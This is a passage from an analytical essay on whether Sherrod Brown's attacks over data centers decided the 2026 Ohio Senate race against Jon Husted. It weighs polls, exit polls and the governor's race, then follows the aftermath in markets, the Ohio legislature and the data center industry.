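| Bowling Green, 7–14 April 2026 | 1,000 registered, ±3.9 | Husted 3 | Ramaswamy 1 |
| Fox News, 28 May–1 June | 1,015 registered, ±3 | Brown 8 | Acton 1 |
| AARP, published 25 June | – | Brown 3 | Acton 3 |
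| **Brown's first data center ad, week of 6 July** | | | |
| Fox News, published 13 August | – | Brown 8 | – |
| Marist, September | registered voters | Brown 8 | Acton 6 |
| CNN, published 8 October | likely voters, ±4.5 | Brown 6 | Acton 8 |
| Marist, 15–18 October | likely voters, ±4.5 | Brown 4 | Acton 7 |
| Fox News, published 21 October | likely voters, ±2 | Brown 5 | Acton 2 |
| Suffolk, published 28 October | likely voters, ±4.4 | Brown 3 | Acton 4 |
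| *Ohio General Election 2026*, 26–29 October | 2,090 likely, ±2.8 | Brown 2 | Acton 6 |
| **Result, 3 November** | | **Brown 5.3** | **Acton nearly 8** |

The two summer Fox polls come closest to a before-and-after test, but they are imprecise. Each candidate's share has a margin of error of three points, so the lead has a margin of about six. If the August sample was about the same size as June's, the change in the lead has a margin of error of more than eight points. The ads could have moved the race by several points without the polls detecting it.

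Polling averages are steadier, and they showed Brown's lead growing from less than a point in mid-July to two to three points at the end. He won by more than five, so both averages may have understated his support. But if they were wrong by a similar amount each time, he gained about two points while the ads were on the air. That is a rough estimate of the combined effect of everything that changed in those months, including data centers.

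That doesn't quite set an upper limit on the effect of the ads, because polls can't measure how the race would have gone without them. Outside groups were spending heavily for Husted over the same period, and he might have recovered if Brown had talked about something else.

### Was the race a "dead heat"?

The memo described a "dead heat," but Fox had shown Brown leading by eight points in a poll made public six days before the memo. The difference may be partly due to whether the pollsters counted registered or likely voters. In October, Marist Poll had Brown ahead by nine points among registered voters but only four among likely voters. Fox's June sample was of registered voters, and its August sample may have been too. A gap as large as Marist's would reduce an eight-point lead to three points among likely voters, which a campaign committee could describe as a tie.

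The result fell between the two. The final New York Times/Siena poll had Brown ahead 49 to 44, according to Raw Story's *Sherrod Brown topples Husted as Ohio Republicans lose Senate and governor* (2026). That poll and Fox's last one both came very close to the result. The committee was probably too optimistic about Husted in August, unless Brown gained five points afterward, which few of the public polls suggest.

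Husted was also unpopular before the ads. In Fox's June poll, 41 percent of voters had a favorable view of him and 50 percent an unfavorable one, while 53 percent had a favorable view of Brown and 44 percent an unfavorable one. Husted was already behind in most polls when Brown began attacking him over data centers, though the memo called the issue an anchor around his neck.

### What the exit poll can show

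The most direct evidence from election day is the exit polling in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Exit pollsters question voters leaving a sample of polling places, usually survey early and mail voters separately, and then adjust the answers to match the actual vote. CBS found that data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters nationally, though not the most important issue. Large majorities nationally and in every Senate battleground opposed having one built in their community, and most of those opponents voted for Democrats.

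The poll doesn't establish that data centers won votes for Democrats. A lifelong Democrat who dislikes data centers can truthfully call them a major factor and still have been certain to vote for Brown. Voters could also have several major factors. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a data center in their area too, yet they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

In the June Fox poll, 72 percent of Ohio Democrats, 64 percent of independents and 59 percent of Republicans opposed an AI data center in their area, according to Fox News' *Democratic unity, Republican crossovers shape Ohio Senate race* (2026). Husted had the support of 86 percent of Republicans. Even if the other 14 percent all opposed a data center, 45 percent of Republicans must have opposed one and supported Husted anyway, which is at least three-quarters of the Republican opponents.

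This was before Brown's ads, which were meant to connect the dislike of data centers to Husted personally. In June, many voters may not have known his record. The ads could have persuaded some of them, but had to overcome party loyalty, which the national exit poll suggests mostly held.

Voters can also oppose a data center near them without opposing data centers in general. In April, Alexander and colleagues found that 62 percent of Ohio voters had an unfavorable view of data center construction in their own community, while 24 percent had a favorable one. Views of construction in the United States overall were evenly split, at 42 percent each. Only 36 percent of voters knew of a proposal near them, and 26 percent had heard a lot about data centers. Someone who objects to a nearby data center has a reason to be angry at a county commissioner, but not necessarily at a senator.

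### How many voters would have had to switch

A voter who switches from Husted to Brown changes the margin by two votes, because Husted loses one and Brown gains one. For data centers alone to explain Brown's final margin of 5.3 points, almost 2.7 percent of voters, or about 125,000 people, would have had to switch because of them. On election night, when Brown's lead stood at about two points, a 1 percent switch would have been enough to explain it.

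That is roughly one in 18 of the people who would otherwise have voted for Husted. If they opposed data centers at the same rate as Republicans did in June, about one in ten of the data center opponents among them would have had to leave him over the issue.

In June, 31 percent of Husted's supporters, or about 14 percent of all voters, told Fox they might change their minds. The ads would have needed to win over about a fifth of those supporters. That's possible, but it would be a lot for one issue in a state where most people vote by party, especially since the same voters could have left Husted for other reasons.

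A Republican who stayed home changed the margin half as much as one who switched to Brown. If data centers only discouraged people from voting for Husted, without moving them to Brown, it would have taken about 250,000 such voters to account for Brown's margin.

A smaller effect is easier to believe. If data centers moved half a percent of voters from his opponent to Brown, they added one point to his margin, and if they moved 1 percent, they added two. An effect of either size would have mattered in a closer race but would not have changed the winner of this one.

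### Trump and prices

Trump's unpopularity better explains most of the change since 2024. When he won Ohio that year, 52 percent of its voters viewed him favorably and 46 percent unfavorably, according to Fox News. By June 2026 the figures were 42 and 57, a 21-point drop in net favorability. In the June poll, 46 percent of voters worried that Husted was too close to Trump, while 39 percent worried that Brown was too liberal.

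In October, 40 percent of likely voters told Marist Poll that their vote for Congress was mainly a vote against Trump, and 21 percent said it was mainly a vote for him. These answers have the same weakness as the exit poll on data centers, since many of the 40 percent would have voted Democratic under any Republican president. But Trump's falling popularity fits the timing, because he had lost support in Ohio before July and Republicans in both statewide races lost support as he did.

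Democrats' results in other states support the same conclusion. *Ohio Democrat Sherrod Brown makes comeback with Senate win* (Zuckerman and Tobias, 2026) reported that Democrats also flipped Senate seats in Texas, North Carolina and South Carolina. Trump had won Texas by about 14 points and South Carolina by about 18 in 2024, more than his 11 in Ohio. A Democrat could evidently win a state like Ohio in 2026 without running against Jon Husted's record. Data centers were unpopular in other states too and may have helped Democrats there, but that would make them part of a national mood rather than a problem specific to Husted.

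Two polls help separate Brown's support from his party's. In Bowling Green's April poll, Ohio voters preferred a Republican candidate for Congress by five points and Husted led by three, so Brown was doing two points better than a typical Democrat. In Marist's October poll, likely voters preferred a Democrat for Congress by two points and Brown led by four, so his advantage over his party was again two points. Among Marist's registered voters, it was four. The samples are small and the pollsters differ, but the party's standing had improved by at least seven points and Brown's advantage over his party by no more than two. An attack that hurt Husted specifically should have mainly increased Brown's advantage over his party.

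Prices are harder to separate from data centers. In Fox's June poll, 43 percent of respondents named inflation and high prices as the most important issue in their vote for Senate, and those voters favored Brown by 14 points. Health care came second at 12 percent. Data centers weren't among the eight choices, so someone furious about an electricity bill would presumably have chosen inflation, even if they blamed data centers for the bill.

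*OEC Ohio Survey Results 2026* (2026), from the Ohio Environmental Council, an advocacy group, reports that 82 percent of voters surveyed in March believed AI and data centers were driving up household energy costs. Bowling Green's pollsters let people answer that data centers were neither good nor bad for energy costs, and 60 percent still called them mostly bad.

Brookings observed in August that candidates were combining affordability, data centers and electricity rates "into a single narrative". Brown's ads did this, which may be the best argument for the memo. Usually no candidate on the ballot is to blame for inflation. Data centers let Brown blame part of it on Husted, who had nothing to do with grocery prices but had promoted an industry that was helping to raise electricity prices. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether voters cared about prices or data centers, because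 the ads used data centers to connect Husted to rising prices.

Even so, data centers weren't the Democrats' only strong issue. Brown (2026), in *New York Times/Siena*, told his supporters that Ohio voters trusted the Democratic Senate candidate over the Republican on data centers by ten points. That was well above his three-point lead in the Times/Siena poll that Political Wire's *Sherrod Brown Holds Small Lead in Ohio Senate Race* (2026) reported in early October. But Democrats had the same advantage on health care, which Brown listed first. The poll therefore doesn't support the memo's claim that data centers were hurting Husted more than anything else, because they didn't stand out from Brown's other issues.

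### Brown's familiarity and campaign spending

Brown began the race better known and better liked. In the August 2025 Emerson poll, 44 percent of voters viewed him favorably, compared with 33 percent for Husted, even though Brown trailed by six points. In June 2026, 68 percent of Brown's supporters told Fox they were voting mainly for him, and 30 percent said they were voting mainly against Husted.

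Familiarity helps explain why Brown could compete in a Republican state, but not why he won in 2026 after losing in 2024, when Ohioans knew him just as well. Between the two races, the president's standing, the cost of living, Brown's opponent and the importance of data centers had changed. David Niven, the University of Cincinnati political scientist, told Stevenson before the vote that the result would begin as "a reaction to Trump". He also thought Ohioans had become much more Republican over a dozen years without becoming equally conservative, which left an opening for a candidate who could convince them he was on their side.

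Spending doesn't explain Brown's win either, because Husted's side had more money. Campaign fundraising and outside spending totaled at least $220 million for Husted and about $165 million for Brown. In an October fundraising appeal, Brown put Republican spending at $270 million. The totals exaggerate Husted's advantage a little, because Brown's own campaign had raised over three times as much as Husted's, and candidates can buy television time for less than outside groups. Stations must offer candidates their lowest rates in the last 60 days before a general election but can charge outside groups more. Brown may have had nearly as much airtime for less money, but nothing suggests that he advertised far more than Husted.

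### The race for governor

The governor's race on the same ballot is a useful comparison. Trump, prices and turnout affected both Republican candidates, but only Husted had spent six years promoting data centers in state government.

Both candidates for governor had gone further than Brown or Husted in opposing data centers. Amy Acton, the Democrat, proposed her conditional moratorium in July, and Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican, followed in August with what he called an "Ohioans-first data center pledge". NPR's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026) describes the pledge as a call for new legislation and a moratorium on construction until that legislation passed. Ramaswamy also wanted data center companies to pay the power bills of people who live nearby, which was the basis of his promise of free electricity. He told voters that data centers were the concern he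 heard about most often after property taxes.

Acton argued that Ohio couldn't trust Ramaswamy to protect communities from "his fellow big-tech billionaires". He had praised the building boom a year earlier, so he too could be accused of changing his position before an election. But he hadn't negotiated with the companies or announced their projects, and he was now offering voters a halt in construction, which Husted wasn't.

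Ramaswamy lost by nearly eight points and Husted by 5.3. If Husted's record on data centers had been the biggest liability for any Republican in Ohio, he should have done worse than Ramaswamy, but he did more than two points better. The trend also fits the memo poorly, because four months of ads about data centers didn't help Brown pull away from the rest of his ticket. In Fox's June poll, Brown's lead was seven points larger than Acton's, partly because 14 percent of his supporters planned to vote for Ramaswamy. Political Wire's figures for the same pollster show that the difference was three points by October, and on election day Acton won by more than Brown.

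Ramaswamy had problems of his own. He was a businessman who had never held office, and late in the campaign he ran an attack ad featuring Acton's estranged mother. Husted said he "would not have run" it. Raw Story reported that some Republican strategists feared a backlash against the whole ticket. Without that ad, Ramaswamy might have finished ahead of Husted.

The comparison also can't detect an effect that the two races shared. If voters punished every Republican for data centers, or rewarded Acton for her moratorium as much as Brown for his ads, the issue could have mattered a good deal in both races without producing a difference between them. So the governor's race is fairly good evidence that data centers didn't hurt Husted in particular, but it offers little evidence on whether they hurt Republicans in general.

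### One city, two votes

Voters could oppose a data center without voting for Brown. In Wilmington, about 80 percent of voters rejected rezoning land for one on the same day as the Senate election. Brown had lost surrounding Clinton County by 45.5 points in 2024.

If Clinton County had moved toward Brown by the same nine points as the state, he would still have lost it by more than 36 points, with about 29 percent of the vote to Husted's 66. In a city that voted the same way, even if everyone who supported the rezoning chose Husted, another 46 percent of voters would have rejected the data center and still voted for him. More than half of the data center's opponents would therefore have supported the man Brown called "the face of data centers in Ohio".

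Wilmington is probably less Republican than the county around it, so the real share may be lower. But residents could vote on the rezoning directly, so they didn't need to use the Senate race to stop the project. A separate local vote may even have made it easier for a Republican to oppose a data center and still vote for Husted.

### Evidence that could separate the causes

The most practical test would use precinct results. Researchers could compare precincts near a proposed data center with similar ones farther away, measuring how much each moved toward Brown between 2024 and 2026. Subtracting the change in support for other Democrats in the same precincts would remove most of the effect of Trump and prices. If data centers hurt Husted personally, Brown's remaining gain should be larger near the sites. Delaware County, which Brown lost in 2024 and won in 2026, would be a good place to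 test this because Sunbury voted there on a data center ban. But the county is also suburban, growing and well educated, and places like it have been moving toward Democrats for other reasons, so the county total alone can't show whether data centers helped Brown.

A measure of proximity to data centers would miss voters who were angry about their electricity bills, because they live throughout the state. Advertising records could help measure the issue's effect on them. Television markets don't follow political boundaries, and neighboring counties can see very different amounts of the same ad. If Brown ran more data center ads in one market than in the next, the vote should have shifted by different amounts in counties on either side of the market boundary.

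Interviews with the same voters before July and after November would be better still. Researchers could identify those who switched from Husted to Brown and see whether they had learned about Husted's record on data centers in the meantime or had turned against Trump. An exit poll could provide rougher evidence by asking Ohioans who backed Moreno in 2024 and Brown in 2026 for their main reason. The NRSC could also publish the private poll behind its memo, so that readers could see which other attacks the committee had tested and whether Trump was one of them.

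## What happened after the election

In its August memo, the NRSC forecast that if Husted lost, politicians across the country would keep away from data centers and the campaign against data centers would spread far beyond Ohio. The campaign had already spread by election day, so Husted's defeat can't have caused that. It is too early to judge whether politicians will keep away. In late November, Ohio's legislature was still debating what to do, and there was no public sign that a politician in another state had rejected a data center because Husted lost.

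### How far the campaign had spread by election day

The committee already knew in August that the problem extended beyond Ohio. It called data centers "a sleeper issue for the entire election cycle", in a line Isenstadt quoted. Pennsylvania's governor signed his order restricting them on the date of the memo, and New York's governor had imposed a moratorium the month before.

That same week, eleven weeks before Ohio voted, Axios described other politicians backing away from data centers or attacking opponents over them. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had once called his state "the epicenter of AI development" but was now trying to restrict data centers in rural areas and end their tax incentives. In Wisconsin, Tom Tiffany, the Republican candidate for governor, was running ads against "data center David Crowley", his Democratic opponent.

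NPR's analysis implies that campaigns and outside groups had spent roughly $20 million on pro-Democratic ads that mentioned data centers by the end of August. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) put Democratic spending on ads against data centers at $140 million by election day. The two figures may have been counted differently, but the gap is so large that most of the money was probably spent in the last two months.

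Some of the ads closely resembled Brown's. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews unseated Republican Senator Graham after calling her "Data Center Darline" and accusing her of caring more about Trump's data center plans than about the cost of living. Graham had received $4.5 million from the AI industry. Andrews may have borrowed the idea from Ohio, but she used it before the Ohio result was known.

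The same is true of the local measures outside Ohio, which voters decided on the same day as Ohio's. Nearly all of them also went against data centers.

### Who blamed data centers for the defeat

The NRSC had warned companies that they would get the blame if Husted lost. Journalists and Democrats did blame data centers, at least in part, but neither the committee nor Husted appears to have done so in public. Their silence is weak evidence of what they believe. The committee has a reason not to insult potential donors, since it will want the industry's money again in 2028, and it could hardly deny the problem after its own memo leaked.

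Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI issues, told Newsweek that the election "was about costs and corruption". He said voters saw data center builders getting tax breaks while their own utility bills rose, and concluded that the companies had manipulated the system. Like Huynh, Zuckerman and Tobias treated data centers as part of a wider complaint about prices, and they attributed Brown's win to his focus on affordability.

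Newsweek had scored every member of Congress on AI policy, and it reported that members with the most pro-AI records were the most likely to lose. Of the 15 House Republicans who lost, 13 had pro-AI scores.

That doesn't establish the claim, because Newsweek didn't report how many of the winning Republicans also had pro-AI scores. On data centers, Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on a five-point scale and Democrats averaged 1.97. In a year when Republicans lost many seats, most of the losers would have been fairly friendly to data centers even if no voter cared about the issue.

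One of the 13 was Gabe Evans of Colorado, who had sponsored the House version of Husted's bill on electricity costs. Both men lost despite sponsoring the legislation.

### The fall in share prices

Share prices rose at first. On 4 November the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, rose 3 percent, its largest gain on the day after a midterm in 44 years (Gioino, 2026, *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*). The broader S&P 500 gained 1.6 percent.

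The next day the S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent, its largest one-day drop since April 2025, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026). It closed nearly 3 percent below its level on election day. Some of the worst losses were at companies that supply data centers. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD fell 9.3 percent and 17.3 percent, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, fell 9.8 percent. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google's parent company Alphabet, which are among the biggest builders of data centers, each lost between 2 and 4 percent.

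Reporters gave several causes for the fall in tech stocks. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) connected it to voters' rejection of data centers two days earlier. KIRO 7's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) cited the prospect of regulation and worry about the cost of AI infrastructure. Gioino pointed to fear that new Democratic governors would pause construction, weak earnings at some technology companies, and heavy selling overnight in Asia, where South Korea's main index had lost more than 5 percent.

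It is hard to blame the whole fall on voters, because investors knew most of the results before trading opened on 4 November, yet the market rose that day and the much broader fall came a day later. A few companies' shares did drop sharply on 4 November. Vistra, which generates and sells electricity, lost about 14 percent, and Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment for data centers, lost about 13 percent. Gioino attributed both losses to fear of moratoriums, and the votes are a good explanation for them.

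There is also little reason to think investors were reacting to Husted's defeat in particular. They were worried about governors and local bans, which, unlike an Ohio senator, can stop a project.

### The Ohio legislature

Ohio's legislators returned in mid-November with two unfinished bills. House Bill 646, which had stalled in June, would regulate data centers and halve the sales tax exemption for new projects. Senate Bill 374, from Republican Bill Blessing and Democrat Kent Smith, would end new exemptions from 1 October 2027. *Data center action is one question facing Ohio lawmakers* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that the Senate bill got its first hearing on 17 November.

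The Senate bill would change little at first, since DeWine has already paused new exemptions. A governor could still lift that pause before October 2027. After that date, the bill would stop any governor from restoring the exemption without the legislature's consent. Smith also wants the state to recover some of the tax it has already waived. Companies with signed agreements would presumably fight that in court.

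At the hearing, Republican Senator George Lang asked whether the sponsors would accept a deal to end both the tax break and local moratoriums. Focal News' *Bipartisan Ohio Bill Aims to End Data Center Tax Break* (2026) reports that Blessing replied that the state would probably have to take over decisions about sites, as the Ohio Power Siting Board does for power plants. He argued that the state could negotiate better terms than a township or village.

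Blessing is probably right about bargaining power, because a village of a few thousand people can't easily match a large developer's lawyers. But the trade could be very good for Amazon, Meta and Google. They would give up almost nothing, because they would keep their existing exemptions, and they would no longer have to worry about moratoriums. The state would also be taking away a local power that residents of 18 communities had just used.

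Lang doubted that Ohio needed the money. He said one data center in Butler County would pay upfront fees far larger than the sales tax it would have owed over a decade. Blessing wanted to use the revenue for schools. He said that without it, there would be more school cuts and more requests for local taxes.

Legislative leaders sounded open to a deal but made no promises. Senate President Rob McColley said everything legislators had discussed before was "up for discussion now", according to The Highland County Press' *Will Ohio lawmakers pass data center legislation during lame duck?*. House Speaker Matt Huffman called House Bill 646 "a good bill" that needed more work. Nickie Antonio, the Senate's Democratic leader, wanted legislators to pay attention to the local votes. Conserve Ohio, the group behind the proposed constitutional ban, demanded a 12-month statewide moratorium by the end of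 the year, but neither bill includes one.

Focal News thought the Senate bill was unlikely to pass. Blessing told the Statehouse News Bureau that if the effort stalled again, lobbying might be the reason, and he called the industry's alliance of business and labor "very formidable". Both bills expire when the two-year session ends in December. Passing Senate Bill 374 would be a retreat from the state's old policy of using incentives to attract data centers. House Bill 646 would keep half of the incentive, so Ohio would still try to attract them, but on stricter terms.

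### Acton and Brown

Amy Acton will have more power over data centers as governor than Brown will have as a senator. In late November, Donaldson and The Highland County Press still described her plans in terms of the conditional moratorium she had proposed as a candidate. Donaldson noted that the legislature would have to approve much of it.

One of her conditions, that developers use only union labor, might help her get it by guaranteeing construction unions the work on any project that went ahead. If those unions came to support her plan, the alliance Blessing described would be weaker.

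Acton can do some things without a new law. DeWine paused the tax exemption that way, so she can presumably keep the pause. She will also choose the state's utility regulators (Henry, 2026, *Candidates Highlight Data Center Plans. Next Ohio Governor Will Select Regulators*). Members of the utilities commission serve staggered five-year terms, so she can't replace them all at once. But her appointees could help decide whether utilities other than AEP Ohio must make data centers pay for the power capacity they reserve. Her first appointment will be an early sign of how strict she intends to be.

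Brown doesn't appear to have announced any plan for data center legislation in the Senate. Of his campaign promises, Congress could do the most about making data centers pay for their own power.

Democrats will control the Senate from January and could bring up Martin Heinrich's mandatory bill. With 56 seats, they would need at least four Republican votes to reach 60, the threshold Husted's bill missed in September. Trump could also veto Heinrich's bill. Whether Brown backs it and pushes for a vote will show how much of his campaign message he intends to turn into law.

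### Developers and the industry

As of early December, no developer is known to have publicly abandoned an Ohio project because of the vote. Smartland Energy came closest in Upper Sandusky, where it said it would reflect on the result. The votes left Amazon's possible projects in Sunbury and Trenton in doubt. There is no sign that the election contributed to SB Energy's decision to shrink its Pike County site.

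Some Ohio officials kept approving projects for data centers. Pike County's commissioners approved outline terms with SB Energy 15 days after the election, and state regulators approved two gas plants for data centers later in the month. These decisions are only weak evidence against the NRSC's forecast, because none of these officials ran much risk of ending up like Husted. The Pike County project had little organized opposition, and voters don't elect the regulators.

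The industry's most visible response came the day after the election, when Infrastructure for America, a group whose members include the data center companies Compass, Digital Realty, QTS and Vantage, published what it called a "good actor pledge", according to The VW Independent. The companies promised to operate openly, invest in the places where they build and avoid straining local power and water supplies. The group must have prepared the pledge before the results came in, so it was probably responding to the long backlash and not to the vote.

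The pledge is at least an attempt to answer the NRSC's question about why a community should want a data center. It will mean more if the companies change how they act in particular places. Vantage, for example, is building the data center near Millersport, where residents objected at an August hearing to the gas plant that would power it.

### Whether other politicians will stay away

The NRSC expected politicians to avoid data centers altogether, but Keith Durkin, a sociologist at Ohio Northern University, expected them only to set tougher terms. He told Rogelberg that a strong vote against data centers in Ohio would signal to legislatures across the country that they should concentrate on protecting electricity customers, transparency and grid security. Ohio leaders' statements in November fit his forecast better. Huffman still wanted data centers, but he wanted them to pay for their power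 and build on old industrial sites.

Politicians in other states have reasons to be careful about data centers regardless of the Ohio race. CBS News found large majorities against a local data center in every Senate battleground state. Republicans also have to consider Trump, who wrote in August that communities would refuse data centers only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor".

Most state legislatures meet in 2027, and their decisions will test the NRSC's forecast. If several other states repeal tax breaks like Ohio's, or if the new Democratic governors who worried investors halt construction, the committee will have been largely right about the retreat. Connecting that retreat to Husted's defeat would take more specific evidence, such as a governor or legislator who supported data centers until November, faced no campaign against them at home, and cited the defeat as the reason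 for changing sides.
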